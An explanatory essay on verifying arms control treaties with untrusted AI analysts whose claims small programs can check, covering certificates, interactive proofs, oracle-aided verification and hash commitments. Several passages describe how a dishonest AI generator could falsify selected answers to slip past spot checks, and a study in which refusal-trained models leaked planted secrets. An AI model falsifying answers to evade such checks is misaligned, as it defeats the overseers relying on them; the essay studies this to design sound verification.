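# Arms control verification with capable AI and simple checkers

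## What a checkable certificate is and why rival states might want one

Arms control verification means finding out whether states keep the limits they have agreed to. It can involve counting deployed missiles, checking that plutonium from a power programme stays in that programme, or determining whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb test. Much of the work is analysis, in which inspectors and intelligence officers compare official statements, measurements, satellite pictures and shipping records and look for inconsistencies. Large AI systems can read far more of this material than any inspectorate's staff can, so a state that wants assurance has a reason to use them.

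The output of one treaty party's AI is worth little to the other parties. A large model consists of billions of numbers set by a training process. An outside expert cannot tell from those numbers how the model will behave on next month's data, and tests cover only the cases the testers thought to try. Somebody could have trained the model to overlook one type of missile canister, and the tests might never reveal it. Each state could run its own model instead, but if the models disagreed about a site, the governments would again argue about whose analysts to believe. Building a model jointly would mostly shift the suspicion to whoever supplied the training data and the computers.

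One way around this is to have the AI produce something both sides can check, so that neither has to trust the AI. A *certificate* is data that lets a checker confirm a claim with far less work than it took to find the answer. The *generator* is the capable, untrusted AI system that does the analysis and outputs the certificate. The *checker* is a small program, short enough for both sides to inspect, that accepts or rejects certificates.

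Such a scheme needs two properties. *Soundness* means that the checker rejects a false claim, always or with a stated high probability, whatever the generator outputs to support it. *Completeness* means that a true claim has a certificate the checker accepts. The *inspecting state* wants assurance, and the *inspected state* is the one whose compliance is in question. Under a mutual treaty, each state has both roles. The inspecting state depends mainly on soundness. Completeness matters more to the inspected state, which could not otherwise show that it kept its word.

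### A worked example: how much plutonium could be missing?

Take a state with two plants that handle plutonium. It could have diverted d1 kilograms at the first and d2 kilograms at the second, neither number being negative, and the inspecting state wants an upper limit on the total. Suppose the evidence supports three constraints:

- d1 ≤ 3
- d2 ≤ 4
- d1 + 2·d2 ≤ 7

The first two might come from the precision of the measurements at each plant. The third could reflect a shared limit, such as the number of unobserved truck journeys, with each kilogram from the second plant taking up twice as much space as one from the first. The benchmark is the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can no longer rule out a bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kg.

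The generator's claim is that the total cannot exceed 5 kg. Its certificate is a list of weights, one per constraint: ½, 0 and ½. The checker multiplies each constraint by its weight and adds up the results:

½·d1 + ½·(d1 + 2·d2) ≤ ½·3 + ½·7

The left side comes to d1 + d2 and the right side to 5. So d1 + d2 ≤ 5, and that limit is 3 kg short of a significant quantity.

Adding the first two constraints gives a limit of 7 kg, which is also below 8, so the weights 1, 1 and 0 are a valid certificate too. It is weaker because it leaves a margin of only 1 kg. No generator can prove a limit below 5 kg, because d1 = 3 and d2 = 2 satisfy all three constraints and add up to 5.

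A sound checker has to test that no weight is negative, as well as testing the sums. Otherwise, a generator could "prove" a limit that is too low. For example, the weights 0, −1 and 1 subtract the second constraint from the third. The left side is again d1 + d2, and the right side is 7 − 4 = 3. A checker that tested only the sums would accept this limit of 3 kg, even though 3 kg and 2 kg remain possible. The derivation is invalid because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

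Completeness follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, the branch of mathematics that finds the largest or smallest value of a total under constraints like these. The theorem guarantees that if the constraints are consistent with one another and imply an upper limit on the total, some set of non-negative weights proves that limit.

The opposite answer can also have a certificate. Suppose the third constraint turned out to be unfounded and the second plant's limit were 6 kg. The generator could then output the pair d1 = 3, d2 = 6, and the checker would confirm by substitution that it satisfies every constraint and totals 9 kg. This would show that someone could have taken a bomb's worth of plutonium without contradicting the evidence, but not that anyone did. A rejected certificate establishes even less, because the claim may be false or the generator may have produced a faulty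 certificate for a true claim.

### Why checking is easier than searching

A program has to search among all the possible combinations of constraints to find the weights, but it can check them with one pass of multiplication and addition. With two plants the difference is trivial, and even for a whole country an ordinary computer can solve a purely linear problem quickly, so the checker's advantage here is more in simpler code than in speed. A good solver is a large piece of software full of numerical shortcuts, while the checker fits on a page. The difference in running time grows when the problem contains yes-or-no choices, such as whether a truck went to a particular site, because each added choice can double the number of combinations. The generator also has to read the records and identify which constraints matter, and the checker repeats none of that search.

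The result depends on the constraints being true, however. If an unmeasured tank at the second plant makes d2 ≤ 4 false, the checker will still accept the 5 kg limit, because it checks only the arithmetic. A third plant that the state never declared would not appear in the sum at all. No improvement in the generator can remove this limit on what anyone can certify.

### Where the idea comes from

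The idea predates large AI models by decades, and its modern form owes a good deal to a software bug. In 1991 LEDA, a library of algorithms by the computer scientists Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, gained a program that tests whether a network of points and lines is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find the bug. According to *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011), they decided that a yes or no was not enough for such a complex question, and that a program should output a proof its user can easily check.

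The program already justified its answer for planar networks by outputting a drawing, but it gave no reason for its "no" answers. Mehlhorn and Näher supplied one using Kazimierz Kuratowski's 1930 theorem that every non-planar network contains a version of one of two small networks that cannot be drawn without crossings. The improved program identifies this piece. A user checking the answer needs only the easy half of the theorem, that a network containing such a piece cannot be drawn without crossings. The hard half, that every non-planar network contains one, matters to the people who write the program. Similarly, the checker in the plutonium example relies on the fact that inequalities can be added together, and only the guarantee of completeness needs the duality theorem.

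Computer scientists call a program of this kind a certifying algorithm. Mehlhorn dates the name to 2003 in his lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms*, though he and Näher had made the principle the basis of LEDA's design in 1995. The standard survey, which they published with Ross McConnell and Pascal Schweitzer in 2011, covers more than a hundred examples. Mehlhorn lists linear programming duality among the general techniques for building them. He also gives CPLEX, a commercial linear programming solver, as a warning example because it failed on a benchmark problem. Ordinary software errors are therefore enough reason to want certificates, even if nobody cheats.

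Another advantage Mehlhorn names is that the owner of a program can keep it secret and publish only the checker. This may matter more between rivals than it did in a software library, because a government could use its best model on treaty data without handing that model to an adversary.

The analogy with AI is imperfect because a certifying algorithm in the LEDA sense provably outputs a certificate with every answer, and nobody can prove that a large AI model will do so. Mehlhorn has a theorem that every deterministic program can, in principle, be made certifying without much loss of speed, but Alkassar and colleagues call the construction artificial, and it requires a proof that the program is correct, which a large model lacks. Completeness means that a certificate exists, but the AI may not find it, and then the states are left without an answer.

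Small checkers can be wrong too. One of LEDA's programs finds the largest possible set of pairs in a network such that no point belongs to two pairs. The published version of its checker, a few dozen lines written by specialists, did not test whether any point belonged to two pairs. This is the same kind of mistake as forgetting the sign of the weights, and it led later researchers to use machine-checked proofs of the checkers themselves.

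In the mid-1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced a related idea called interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. Suppose the prover claims that two networks differ in structure, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels, shows the result to the prover, and asks which network it came from. A powerful enough prover can always answer correctly if the networks differ, but if they have the same structure it can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in twenty rounds out of twenty is below one in a million. This limit on the chance that a false claim passes is called soundness, and here it depends on the verifier's random choices staying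 secret until the prover has answered.

### How states verify treaties now

Arms control verification currently relies on states declaring their treaty-relevant items, sites or activities, and on various ways of checking those declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sorts verification systems by type of treaty. Non-proliferation treaties commit all but ten states to not acquiring nuclear weapons. Under a system called safeguards, these states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors measure the material, compare buildings with their declared layouts, and keep the facilities under surveillance. To detect secret facilities, the IAEA relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services. It can follow up these tips more easily in states that have accepted an extra agreement called an Additional Protocol.

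The United States and the Soviet Union verified their first arms limitation agreements from a distance, using satellites, radar and other equipment that let each state watch the other without needing permission to enter. Diplomats call this equipment *national technical means*. Later treaties added detailed declarations and on-site inspections, in which each side's inspectors visited the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases. To detect nuclear tests, states use a network of some 300 sensor stations, and analysts work out where a signal came from.

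According to Baker, the strongest system of each type has had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but few serious attempts at cheating are known, and undetected violations would not be in the record. The weaker predecessors did fail. Early IAEA safeguards focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

No treaty in force appears to use a certificate scheme like the one described here. Baker's catalogue of methods, which ranges from seals and measurements to human sources and procurement monitoring, includes nothing like it. People do the analysis, and each government or agency trusts its own analysts.

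### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in all, counting heavy bombers as launchers. Verification had deteriorated well before the treaty expired. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that the two sides had made eighteen inspection visits a year. The pandemic stopped the visits in 2020, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld its own.

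What followed is a fair example of verification by national technical means alone. Compliance with the warhead limit is a matter of counting. Yet in its 2024 report, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes in *The Aftermath*, the US State Department could conclude only that Russia was "probably close" to the limit and "may have exceeded" it by a few warheads for part of the year. The evidence was classified, so neither Russia nor any third state could check the reasoning. A certificate might have let them do so, but it would have had to avoid exposing the satellites and other sources behind the count, which is a serious technical problem.

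Negotiations have not produced a replacement for New START. On the day the treaty expired, President Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", but the Arms Control Association, in *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), found no active talks. In October the Russian daily Vedomosti reported in *Рябков* (2026) that Moscow saw no basis yet for resuming its strategic-stability dialogue with Washington. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no arms limits or verification measures. Some older arrangements survive, including the American-Russian agreement to announce certain missile launches in advance.

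The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's bases any time soon. It points to a proposal for "Cooperative Technical Means", under which states would monitor launchers and bombers with national or commercial remote sensing. A certificate scheme looks most attractive for this kind of monitoring, at least in principle, because remote sensing produces more images than people can study closely, which favours AI analysis, and the parties would be especially unlikely to trust one another's analysis.

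But better checking alone would not persuade states to negotiate. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) attributes China's reluctance to accept limits to this gap. *From declaration to feasibility*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that Beijing might tolerate a voluntary three-way ceiling of 700 deployed launchers and bombers, since it is unlikely to reach that number. One line of code could check a list of launchers against such a ceiling, but the three governments would still have to agree on what counts as deployed and whose pictures the list is based on.

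## Which treaty questions have answers a simple program can check

Most treaty questions, like the one about a launcher ceiling, combine a calculation with a dispute over definitions, so a designer has to split a question into separate claims before deciding which of them could have a certificate. Four tests sort the claims:

1. Is the claim precise? Two people who knew all the facts would have to give the same answer. "The state has at most 700 deployed launchers" passes once the treaty defines its terms, while "the state is acting in good faith" does not.
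2. Is its domain finite and fixed in advance? The domain is the set of things the claim covers, such as the bases in a declaration. Both states have to fix it before the generator starts work, because a party that could choose it afterwards would leave out whatever counted against it.
3. Is it a claim that something exists, or that nothing of a kind exists?
4. Does the answer depend on measurement or human judgment? If so, the computation needs an *oracle*, meaning a source outside it, such as a sensor, a database or an analyst, whose answers it uses.

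A claim that is vague or has no fixed domain remains a matter of judgment unless negotiators rewrite it. For other claims, the last two tests determine how much a certificate can prove and how much work it takes to check.

### One example against a whole domain

Suppose a state's declaration lists every missile by serial number, and the treaty forbids listing the same missile at two bases. If a generator finds a duplicate, it can output the two line numbers, and the checker only has to read those two lines. If the generator reports that there are no duplicates, no single pair of lines can prove it, so the checker has to go through the whole list or receive a proof that covers all of it.

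Software engineers met this problem in model checking, which tests whether a program can ever break a stated rule. If it can, most model checkers output a sequence of steps that breaks the rule, which *Certifying Model Checkers* (2001) calls a "certificate of badness". They give no evidence when the rule holds. The paper describes a model checker that does some extra work to generate a proof that the rule holds, a "certificate of goodness", which a simpler program can check.

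In complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, a problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Is there a way to divert 8 kg of plutonium that fits the records?" is in NP because the diversion plan is itself the certificate. A problem is in *co-NP* if every "no" answer has such a certificate. "Does every possible diversion plan conflict with the records?" is in co-NP because one plan that fits would prove the answer is no. Nobody knows a general way to write short certificates for "yes" answers to questions like this second one, and most researchers believe, but have not proved, that none exists.

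Some "none" claims have short certificates, such as the weights in the plutonium example. When all the constraints are linear, a short certificate is guaranteed to exist. If the problem also includes yes-or-no choices, one may still exist but is no longer guaranteed.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, studied the same asymmetry in language models. They asked whether any prompt in a declared set makes a model reveal a secret, which would interest an inspected state whose confidential data passed through a rival's AI. Anyone can check a leak by running the prompt that causes it. Certifying that no prompt in the set causes a leak is co-NP-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems in co-NP. Therefore, no checker using short certificates can be quick, sound and complete for all such models unless NP and co-NP are equal.

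This result applies to models in general, and a designer can sometimes avoid the hard cases. Feng and Stiller identify restricted types of model that can be certified quickly. They also point out that a trusted filter could replace every output that reveals the secret with a harmless one. The filter would then provide the guarantee, so nobody would need to analyse the model.

Finding no leaks in a sample of prompts is weak evidence that a model won't leak a secret. Researchers planted made-up secrets in versions of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and trained the models to refuse requests for the secrets. They ran a fixed set of 4,096 prompts on each of 48 pairings of a secret with a model version. When they ran the prompts one at a time, 30 pairings leaked on at least one prompt. A random sample of 256 prompts would, on average, have missed every leak in 41% of those 30 pairings.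 If only one prompt leaks, an auditor has to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Even the complete check's result depended on how the prompts were run. One pairing leaked its secret when the prompts ran in groups of eight, but not when they ran one at a time. A separate search, which used other prompts and ran the model differently, also recovered that secret. A treaty certificate that something does not exist would likewise hold only for the domain and procedure it states.

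### What interaction adds

The verifier in the shuffled-network example used random questions to check a "none" claim, without needing a proof that covered every relabelling. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows which problems this method can handle. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and co-NP, so precise "none" claims over finite domains have interactive proofs even when no short written proof is known.

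Suppose, for example, that a violation requires two conditions, x and y, each of which is 1 if it holds and 0 if not. The product x·y is then 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If the generator outputs the false claim that no combination is a violation, the claim implies that x·y adds up to 0 over the four combinations, but the actual sum is 1.

The checker first requests the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true answer is x·0 + x·1 = x, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would expose the generator's false total. The generator has to send a different straight line whose two values add up to 0, such as 2x − 1. The checker then picks a random x from 0 to 100, doing all its arithmetic with remainders after division by the prime 101. Two different lines agree at no more than one of these values. If the checker picks 37, the false line gives 73 where the true value is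 37.

The generator must now support a second false claim, that 37·y adds up to 73 over y = 0 and y = 1. It again has to send a false line. The checker picks a random y, say 58, computes 37·58 itself, and compares the result with the line's value at that point. The error goes undetected only if one of the random picks is a point where a false line crosses the true one. The chance of that is at most 2 in 101, and a larger prime makes it smaller. Fifty conditions would take fifty rounds, whereas listing every combination would take more than a thousand trillion entries.

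Interaction reduces only the checker's work. The general theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. Later "doubly efficient" versions cover computations the prover can finish in a reasonable time, such as a search through a large register, and let the checker do much less work than the search took. A transcript of the exchange also proves little to a third state, which cannot tell whether the two parties agreed on the questions beforehand.

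### Claims that depend on outside answers

In the last step of that exchange, the checker had to evaluate x·y at 37 and 58, values that have no real-world meaning. It could do this because x·y is a formula. But if x stood for an analyst's opinion on whether a photograph shows a missile canister, the analyst could answer 0 or 1 and would have no answer for 37. This is why IP = PSPACE does not carry over to computations that use an arbitrary oracle.

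A better protocol cannot fully solve this problem. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that efficient checking is impossible for oracle-aided computations in general. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 answers from analysts, and changing any one of them would change the conclusion. A dishonest generator can falsify one answer and do the rest correctly. A checker that asks the analysts 100 of the questions again has a 1% chance of finding the false answer, and it cannot do much better without repeating most of the work. Allowing the checker and generator to interact does not remove this obstacle, nor does assuming that the generator has limited computing power.

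In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) found a way around this for conclusions that do not depend on any single answer. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To get a false result accepted, a generator then has to falsify more than that fraction of the answers, and spot checks will probably find one of the false ones.

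In their simplest protocol for this case, the generator writes down all its questions and the answers it received, and sends the checker a short value that would reveal any later change to the list. It then uses existing cryptographic methods to prove that the computation gives the claimed result if the listed answers are right. The checker then picks 2/ε random entries, has the generator reveal them, and asks the oracle those questions itself. If more than a fraction ε of the entries are false, the chance that the checker picks none of the false ones is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is never more than about 14%.

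Chen and colleagues show that one run has an error probability of at most one half, even allowing for the other ways of cheating, so ten successive runs reduce it to less than one in a thousand. A run needs 40 oracle queries for ε = 5% and 200 for ε = 1%, whether the original computation made a thousand queries or a billion. They also show that a single query is enough if the oracle follows a simple algebraic formula. Databases can be put in this form, but someone must then supply reliable answers at in-between points like the 37 above.

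In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues made verification more efficient by letting the checker restore the generator to an earlier saved state. The checker asks one question, rewinds, and asks another, so the generator cannot adjust the second answer to fit the first. The method needs no cryptography, which has some appeal because Guan and colleagues cite recent preprints, still under review, that would, if correct, overturn standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

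Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on majority votes by a small image classifier, which served as the oracle. The checker needed a median of 74 to 80 queries, even when the full computation made 67 million, and its chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. The generator took about 60 times as long as computing the vote directly. The test was easy, as they acknowledge. The votes had wide margins, and a checker could have estimated the result without the generator by sampling about as many votes.

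Rewinding a model suits a company checking its own model better than it suits rival states. The checker has to control the machine the model runs on, and the guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the rewind does not reach. An inspected state is unlikely to give a rival that control over its best model. If the inspecting state rewinds its own model instead, the inspected state has no particular reason to believe the result. A jointly controlled machine might satisfy both states, but they would then have to inspect the machine as well as the checker.

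In November, Goldwasser and Kalai's *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) removed the back-and-forth between the generator and the checker. The generator outputs a single proof and can extend it as the computation continues without going back over earlier steps, which could be useful for monitoring that runs for years. The checker needs a secret key so that the generator can't tell which answers the checker will examine.

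The secrecy is hard to avoid. Suppose a computation takes a majority vote over many answers, and a public checker with no randomness of its own examines only a few of them. A cheat can work out which answers will be checked, leave those correct and falsify the rest. Goldwasser and Kalai use this idea to prove that such checkers cannot work for robust computations in general, at least when the public setup data is short. Digital signatures on the oracle's answers would remove the need for both a key and robustness. Without signatures, each inspecting state would need its own key, or would have to pick its questions at random after the generator had fixed its answers, as in the July protocol.

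### Do treaty judgments survive a few wrong answers?

Some counting questions have answers that a simple program can check. For example, a treaty might allow 700 deployed launchers in a country with 1,000 launch sites, each shown in one photograph. The generator labels every site as occupied or empty, and its list shows no more than 700 occupied. If the true number is 760, at least 60 of the 1,000 labels (6%) must be false. Analysts who examine 34 sites at random have about an 88% chance of finding a false label, and with 100 sites the chance is above 99%. Without the list, they would have to examine a few hundred sites to distinguish 760 from 700 about as reliably.

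But if the true number is 702, two false labels are enough to hide the violation. The same 34 checks would catch it about 7% of the time, and catching it 95% of the time would require nearly 780 checks. States often deploy close to a treaty limit, so many real disputes would involve small margins, as the American doubts about Russia's warhead count did.

"None" claims are the worst case. If the claim is that no photograph shows a banned missile, one false label can hide the only missile. A claim that some photograph does show one needs only one oracle query, because the analysts can check the photograph that the generator picks out.

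Chen and colleagues suggest making judgments more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against random mistakes, but not much against a cheat who can choose where to lie. With nine analysts per photograph there would be 9,000 answers, and falsifying five of the nine answers about one photograph would reverse its verdict. Those five are less than 0.06% of the total, so the 2/ε rule would require 3,600 checks, more than the 1,000 needed for a single analyst to look at every photograph. Investigations that follow leads have a similar weakness, because one wrong answer near the start can misdirect all the later questions.

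A treaty can build in a margin by checking only for violations above a certain size, as the IAEA does with the significant quantity. Even then, the margin depends on how many answers a cheat has to falsify. Taking eight kilograms from two or three containers would leave very few false entries, far fewer than taking it in small amounts from hundreds.

These proofs treat an oracle as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question, but two human analysts may honestly disagree about a blurred photograph. A checker that treated every disagreement as a lie would reject honest certificates. Spot checks also cannot reveal that the oracle itself is wrong, because a decoy that fools the analysts will fool them again during the check. The robust protocols therefore look most useful for large counts of clearly defined items, where both states accept the same judges and care mainly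 about large violations.

### Ten treaty questions

The table applies the four tests to questions from existing and expired treaties. "Fully checkable" means both states already hold all the data the claim refers to. "With stated probability" assumes inspectors correctly judge whatever they examine. "Given trusted data" means a program can check the reasoning but not the sensors or records behind it.

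| Treaty question | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did a state's declaration stay within New START's ceiling of 700 deployed launchers? | Fully checkable | The program counts entries on a list that both states hold. |
| Does one declaration list the same missile at two bases? | Fully checkable | Two matching entries prove it, and a scan of the list can rule it out. |
| Do missiles at declared bases carry the declared number of warheads? | With stated probability | Random visits will probably expose widespread false entries but may miss a few. |
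| Do the containers in a declared plutonium store match the inventory? | With stated probability | The chance of detection depends on how many containers are wrong and how many inspectors measure. |
| Is less than 8 kg of plutonium missing from the declared plants? | Given trusted data | The program can check the arithmetic but not the instruments. |
| Did a state announce a missile launch in advance, as it had agreed to? | Given trusted data | The answer needs reliable times for both the launch and the announcement. |
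| Did a seismic signal come from inside a particular state? | Given trusted data | The calculation uses station records and an agreed model of how the waves travel. |
| Is a state free of undeclared enrichment plants? | Judgment | One confirmed plant would prove that it is not, but no complete list of possible sites exists. |
| Is a biological research programme peaceful? | Judgment | The same laboratory work can serve defence or attack. |
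| Do "extraordinary events" justify leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty? | Judgment | The treaty leaves this decision to the state that wants to leave. |

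## Committing to secret declarations before anyone inspects them

Several of those ten answers depend on a list that the inspected state writes itself, and the list is of little use to inspectors if the state can still edit it once it knows the question. Suppose a treaty allows 300 warheads. A state claims to keep 30 in each of ten stores, but the fourth store holds 50. If the state supplies an entry only after inspectors have picked the one store they will visit, the entry can always match their count, and they will never catch the extra 20. If they pick the fourth store, the state writes 50 and pretends that some other store holds 10. If they pick any other store, it writes 30.

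A certificate computed from such a list has the same weakness, because a generator that can adjust the records can make them support almost any claim. The state has to commit to all ten entries before it learns which one matters. The simplest way is to hand over the whole list in advance, which Washington and Moscow have done for missiles and launchers but never for warheads.

### Why states keep their lists to themselves

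The United States gave Russia a draft agreement for such an exchange in June 1995, according to the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005). Under the draft, the two countries would confidentially exchange their total inventories and the number of weapons dismantled each year since 1980. The Russians declined to discuss it, and showed no interest in another draft in 2000. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research calls the disclosure of warhead numbers "a serious stumbling block" in all past attempts to limit non-strategic weapons, which are mostly shorter-range ones.

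The Council saw no persuasive security reason for the five recognised nuclear powers to hide their totals. A list giving the location of every weapon is more dangerous. It could tempt a rival to strike first in a crisis, or make the owner so afraid of a strike that it fires early. The Council thought the United States and Russia could accept this risk, since their submarines at sea would survive an attack. A state with a few dozen weapons, all on land, has a much better reason to refuse to disclose their locations.

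Waiting until the parties trust each other also has drawbacks. A bare total is easier to falsify than an itemised list, and while the states wait, no outsider records which weapons they assemble and dismantle. Official American estimates of Russia's stockpile have been uncertain by as much as 5,000 weapons either way. Inspectors who arrive years later would want records that the state committed to earlier, when it had less reason to falsify them. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* gives this as a reason for nuclear states to commit to their inventories now, without publishing them.

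### Sealing a record with a hash

A *commitment* is a short published value that fixes hidden data, so the owner can reveal the data later but not change them. The Council compares it to a sealed bid at an auction, except that nobody can open the envelope without the bidder's help.

The usual tool is a *hash function*, a procedure that turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash or digest. SHA-256, an American standard, outputs 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the message is one line or a whole archive. The same message always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a very different one. A state can therefore hash an entry, publish the hash and keep the entry secret. When it later reveals the entry, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash.

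A commitment has to be *binding*, meaning that the inspected state cannot later reveal a different entry that fits the published value. It also has to be *hiding*, meaning that the published value gives away nothing about the entry. The inspecting state depends on the binding property, and the inspected state depends on the hiding property.

Binding fails if the inspected state can find a collision, a pair of different messages with the same hash. It could then prepare one entry showing 30 warheads and another showing 50, publish their common hash, and reveal whichever suited it. Finding a collision for a sound 256-bit hash function by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

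A hash can fail to hide a treaty entry even if the hash function is perfect, because the entries are easy to guess. If an entry names one of 200 suspected sites and a number of warheads from 0 to 99, only 20,000 entries are possible. A rival can hash all of them on a laptop in under a second and look for a match. The declaring country can prevent this by adding a long random number, often called a nonce, to each entry before hashing it, because the rival would then have to guess that number as well.

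The length of the random number matters if the secret has to outlast today's computers. The Council's example combines 1,024 random bits with a 160-bit hash. For any possible entry, on average about 10²⁶⁰ random numbers would produce the same hash, so even unlimited computing power could not show which entry was the real one. If the random number is no longer than the hash, this argument fails, and secrecy depends partly on the limits of the rival's computers.

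### From encrypted tables to digests

The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a scheme of this kind in March 1990, for a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Each battalion would send its headquarters a daily encrypted table of its treaty-limited equipment, and the other side would receive a copy. Every line could have its own key. To check a line, inspectors would ask for its plain text and key, encrypt the text themselves and compare the result with the copy they already held.

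Garwin (2001), in *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement*, applied the idea to nuclear warheads and described two ways to test the table. To check for lines that describe nothing real, inspectors could pick a line at random, learn which warhead it described and have that warhead kept in place until they had seen it. To check for warheads missing from the table, they could choose a warhead at a site they were visiting and ask for its line. Dummy lines, each with its own date and time, would hide the total number of warheads.

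Very few officials would consider it because, Garwin writes, they could not dismiss the thought that a table in an adversary's hands might somehow reveal its secrets. The worry was reasonable, since an encrypted table still contains all the information, and a stolen key or a later advance in code-breaking would expose it. His 1990 paper had therefore included a version that deleted so many characters from each encrypted line that the rest could confirm the line but not reveal it. By 2001 he recommended a standard hash function for the same purpose. He argued that the inspecting state lost nothing by this, because the owner of the warheads could always have refused to decrypt a line.

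A state can also refuse to reveal the declaration behind its hash, so a treaty must specify the consequences of refusal, such as an immediate inspection or a finding of violation.

The National Research Council presented both methods in 2005, with one record per weapon giving its serial number, type, assembly date, status and location. It thought states could begin exchanging sealed records long before they agreed to open any. This would give later inspectors a history to check, which a declaration made on the day a treaty was signed could not provide.

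### One value for 1,024 sites

Publishing a separate hash for every record reveals how many records there are, unless the state adds dummies. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, replaces all the hashes with one. For a declaration of 1,024 sites, the inspected state builds it like this:

1. It writes an entry for each site, adds a fresh random number to each and hashes them. This gives 1,024 hashes, the leaves of the tree.
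2. It joins the hashes of sites 1 and 2 end to end and hashes the result, then does the same for sites 3 and 4, and so on. This gives 512 hashes.
3. It repeats the pairing, which gives 256 hashes, then 128, and after ten rounds in all a single hash, the root.

The state publishes only the root, which is 32 bytes long. If the inspectors later ask about site 6, the state sends them that site's entry and random number, along with ten sibling hashes, which are the hashes combined with the entry's branch on the way up to the root. These are the hash of site 5, then the combined hashes for sites 7–8, 1–4, 9–16, 17–32, 33–64, 65–128, 129–256, 257–512 and 513–1,024. At 32 bytes each, the ten hashes total 320 bytes.

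The checker hashes the entry, joins the result to the hash of site 5, hashes again, and continues up the tree until it has computed a root, which takes eleven hash calculations in all. It accepts the entry if this root equals the published one. To get a false entry accepted, the state would need a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash, somewhere along the branch. The inspectors learn nothing about the other 1,023 sites, because each entry includes its own random number. Without those numbers, inspectors who opened site 6 could guess the entry for site 5 and test each guess against its hash.

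Checking one entry in a declaration of about a million takes only 20 sibling hashes, or 640 bytes. As with LEDA's checkers, a short program can still omit a necessary test. For site 6, the checker must confirm that there are exactly ten sibling hashes and that their left-right order matches the number 6. Otherwise the state could answer with a genuine entry for site 7.

### A sealed map of North Korea

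*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposed using such a tree to get around a deadlock in that year's American talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a full declaration of nuclear and missile sites at the start, but North Korea had reason to fear that this would serve as a target list if the talks collapsed. With the escrow, North Korean diplomats could bring a complete declaration to the talks as one hash on a piece of paper.

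The tree has a leaf for every point on a map grid. The points are one minute of latitude and longitude apart, slightly over a mile by slightly under one, and 151,200 of them cover the country and its surroundings. Each point's two coordinates are written in binary and joined to form an 18-digit key, which gives the path from the root to that point's leaf. Opening a point takes 18 sibling hashes, or 576 bytes. Philippe and colleagues expected only 100 to 200 real sites, so nearly all the leaves would commit to "nothing here". The empty leaves also need random numbers, or anyone could recognise them and see where the sites were.

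Each site's entry has two layers. The outer layer holds the facility's type, coordinates and status, a random number from North Korea and another from the inspectors. The inspectors' number proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. The outer layer also contains a hash of the inner layer, which lists warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium, so North Korea could reveal that a storage site exists months before revealing what is in it. The inner layer needs its own random number, or the inspectors could work out the warhead count from the hash as soon as they saw the outer layer.

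In the case that Philippe and colleagues work through, North Korea freezes production, commits to the inventory of every site and agrees not to move anything between them. It then opens one site at a time to inspectors, who compare the contents with the entry and tag the items. The inspection tests whether the declaration is correct, while the commitment proves only that North Korea wrote the entry at the outset. If an entry says 30 warheads and the bunker holds 50, the checker will accept the opening, and only the inspectors counting warheads in the bunker will discover that the entry is false. Even 32 random bytes would look the same as a genuine root until somebody asked to see an entry.

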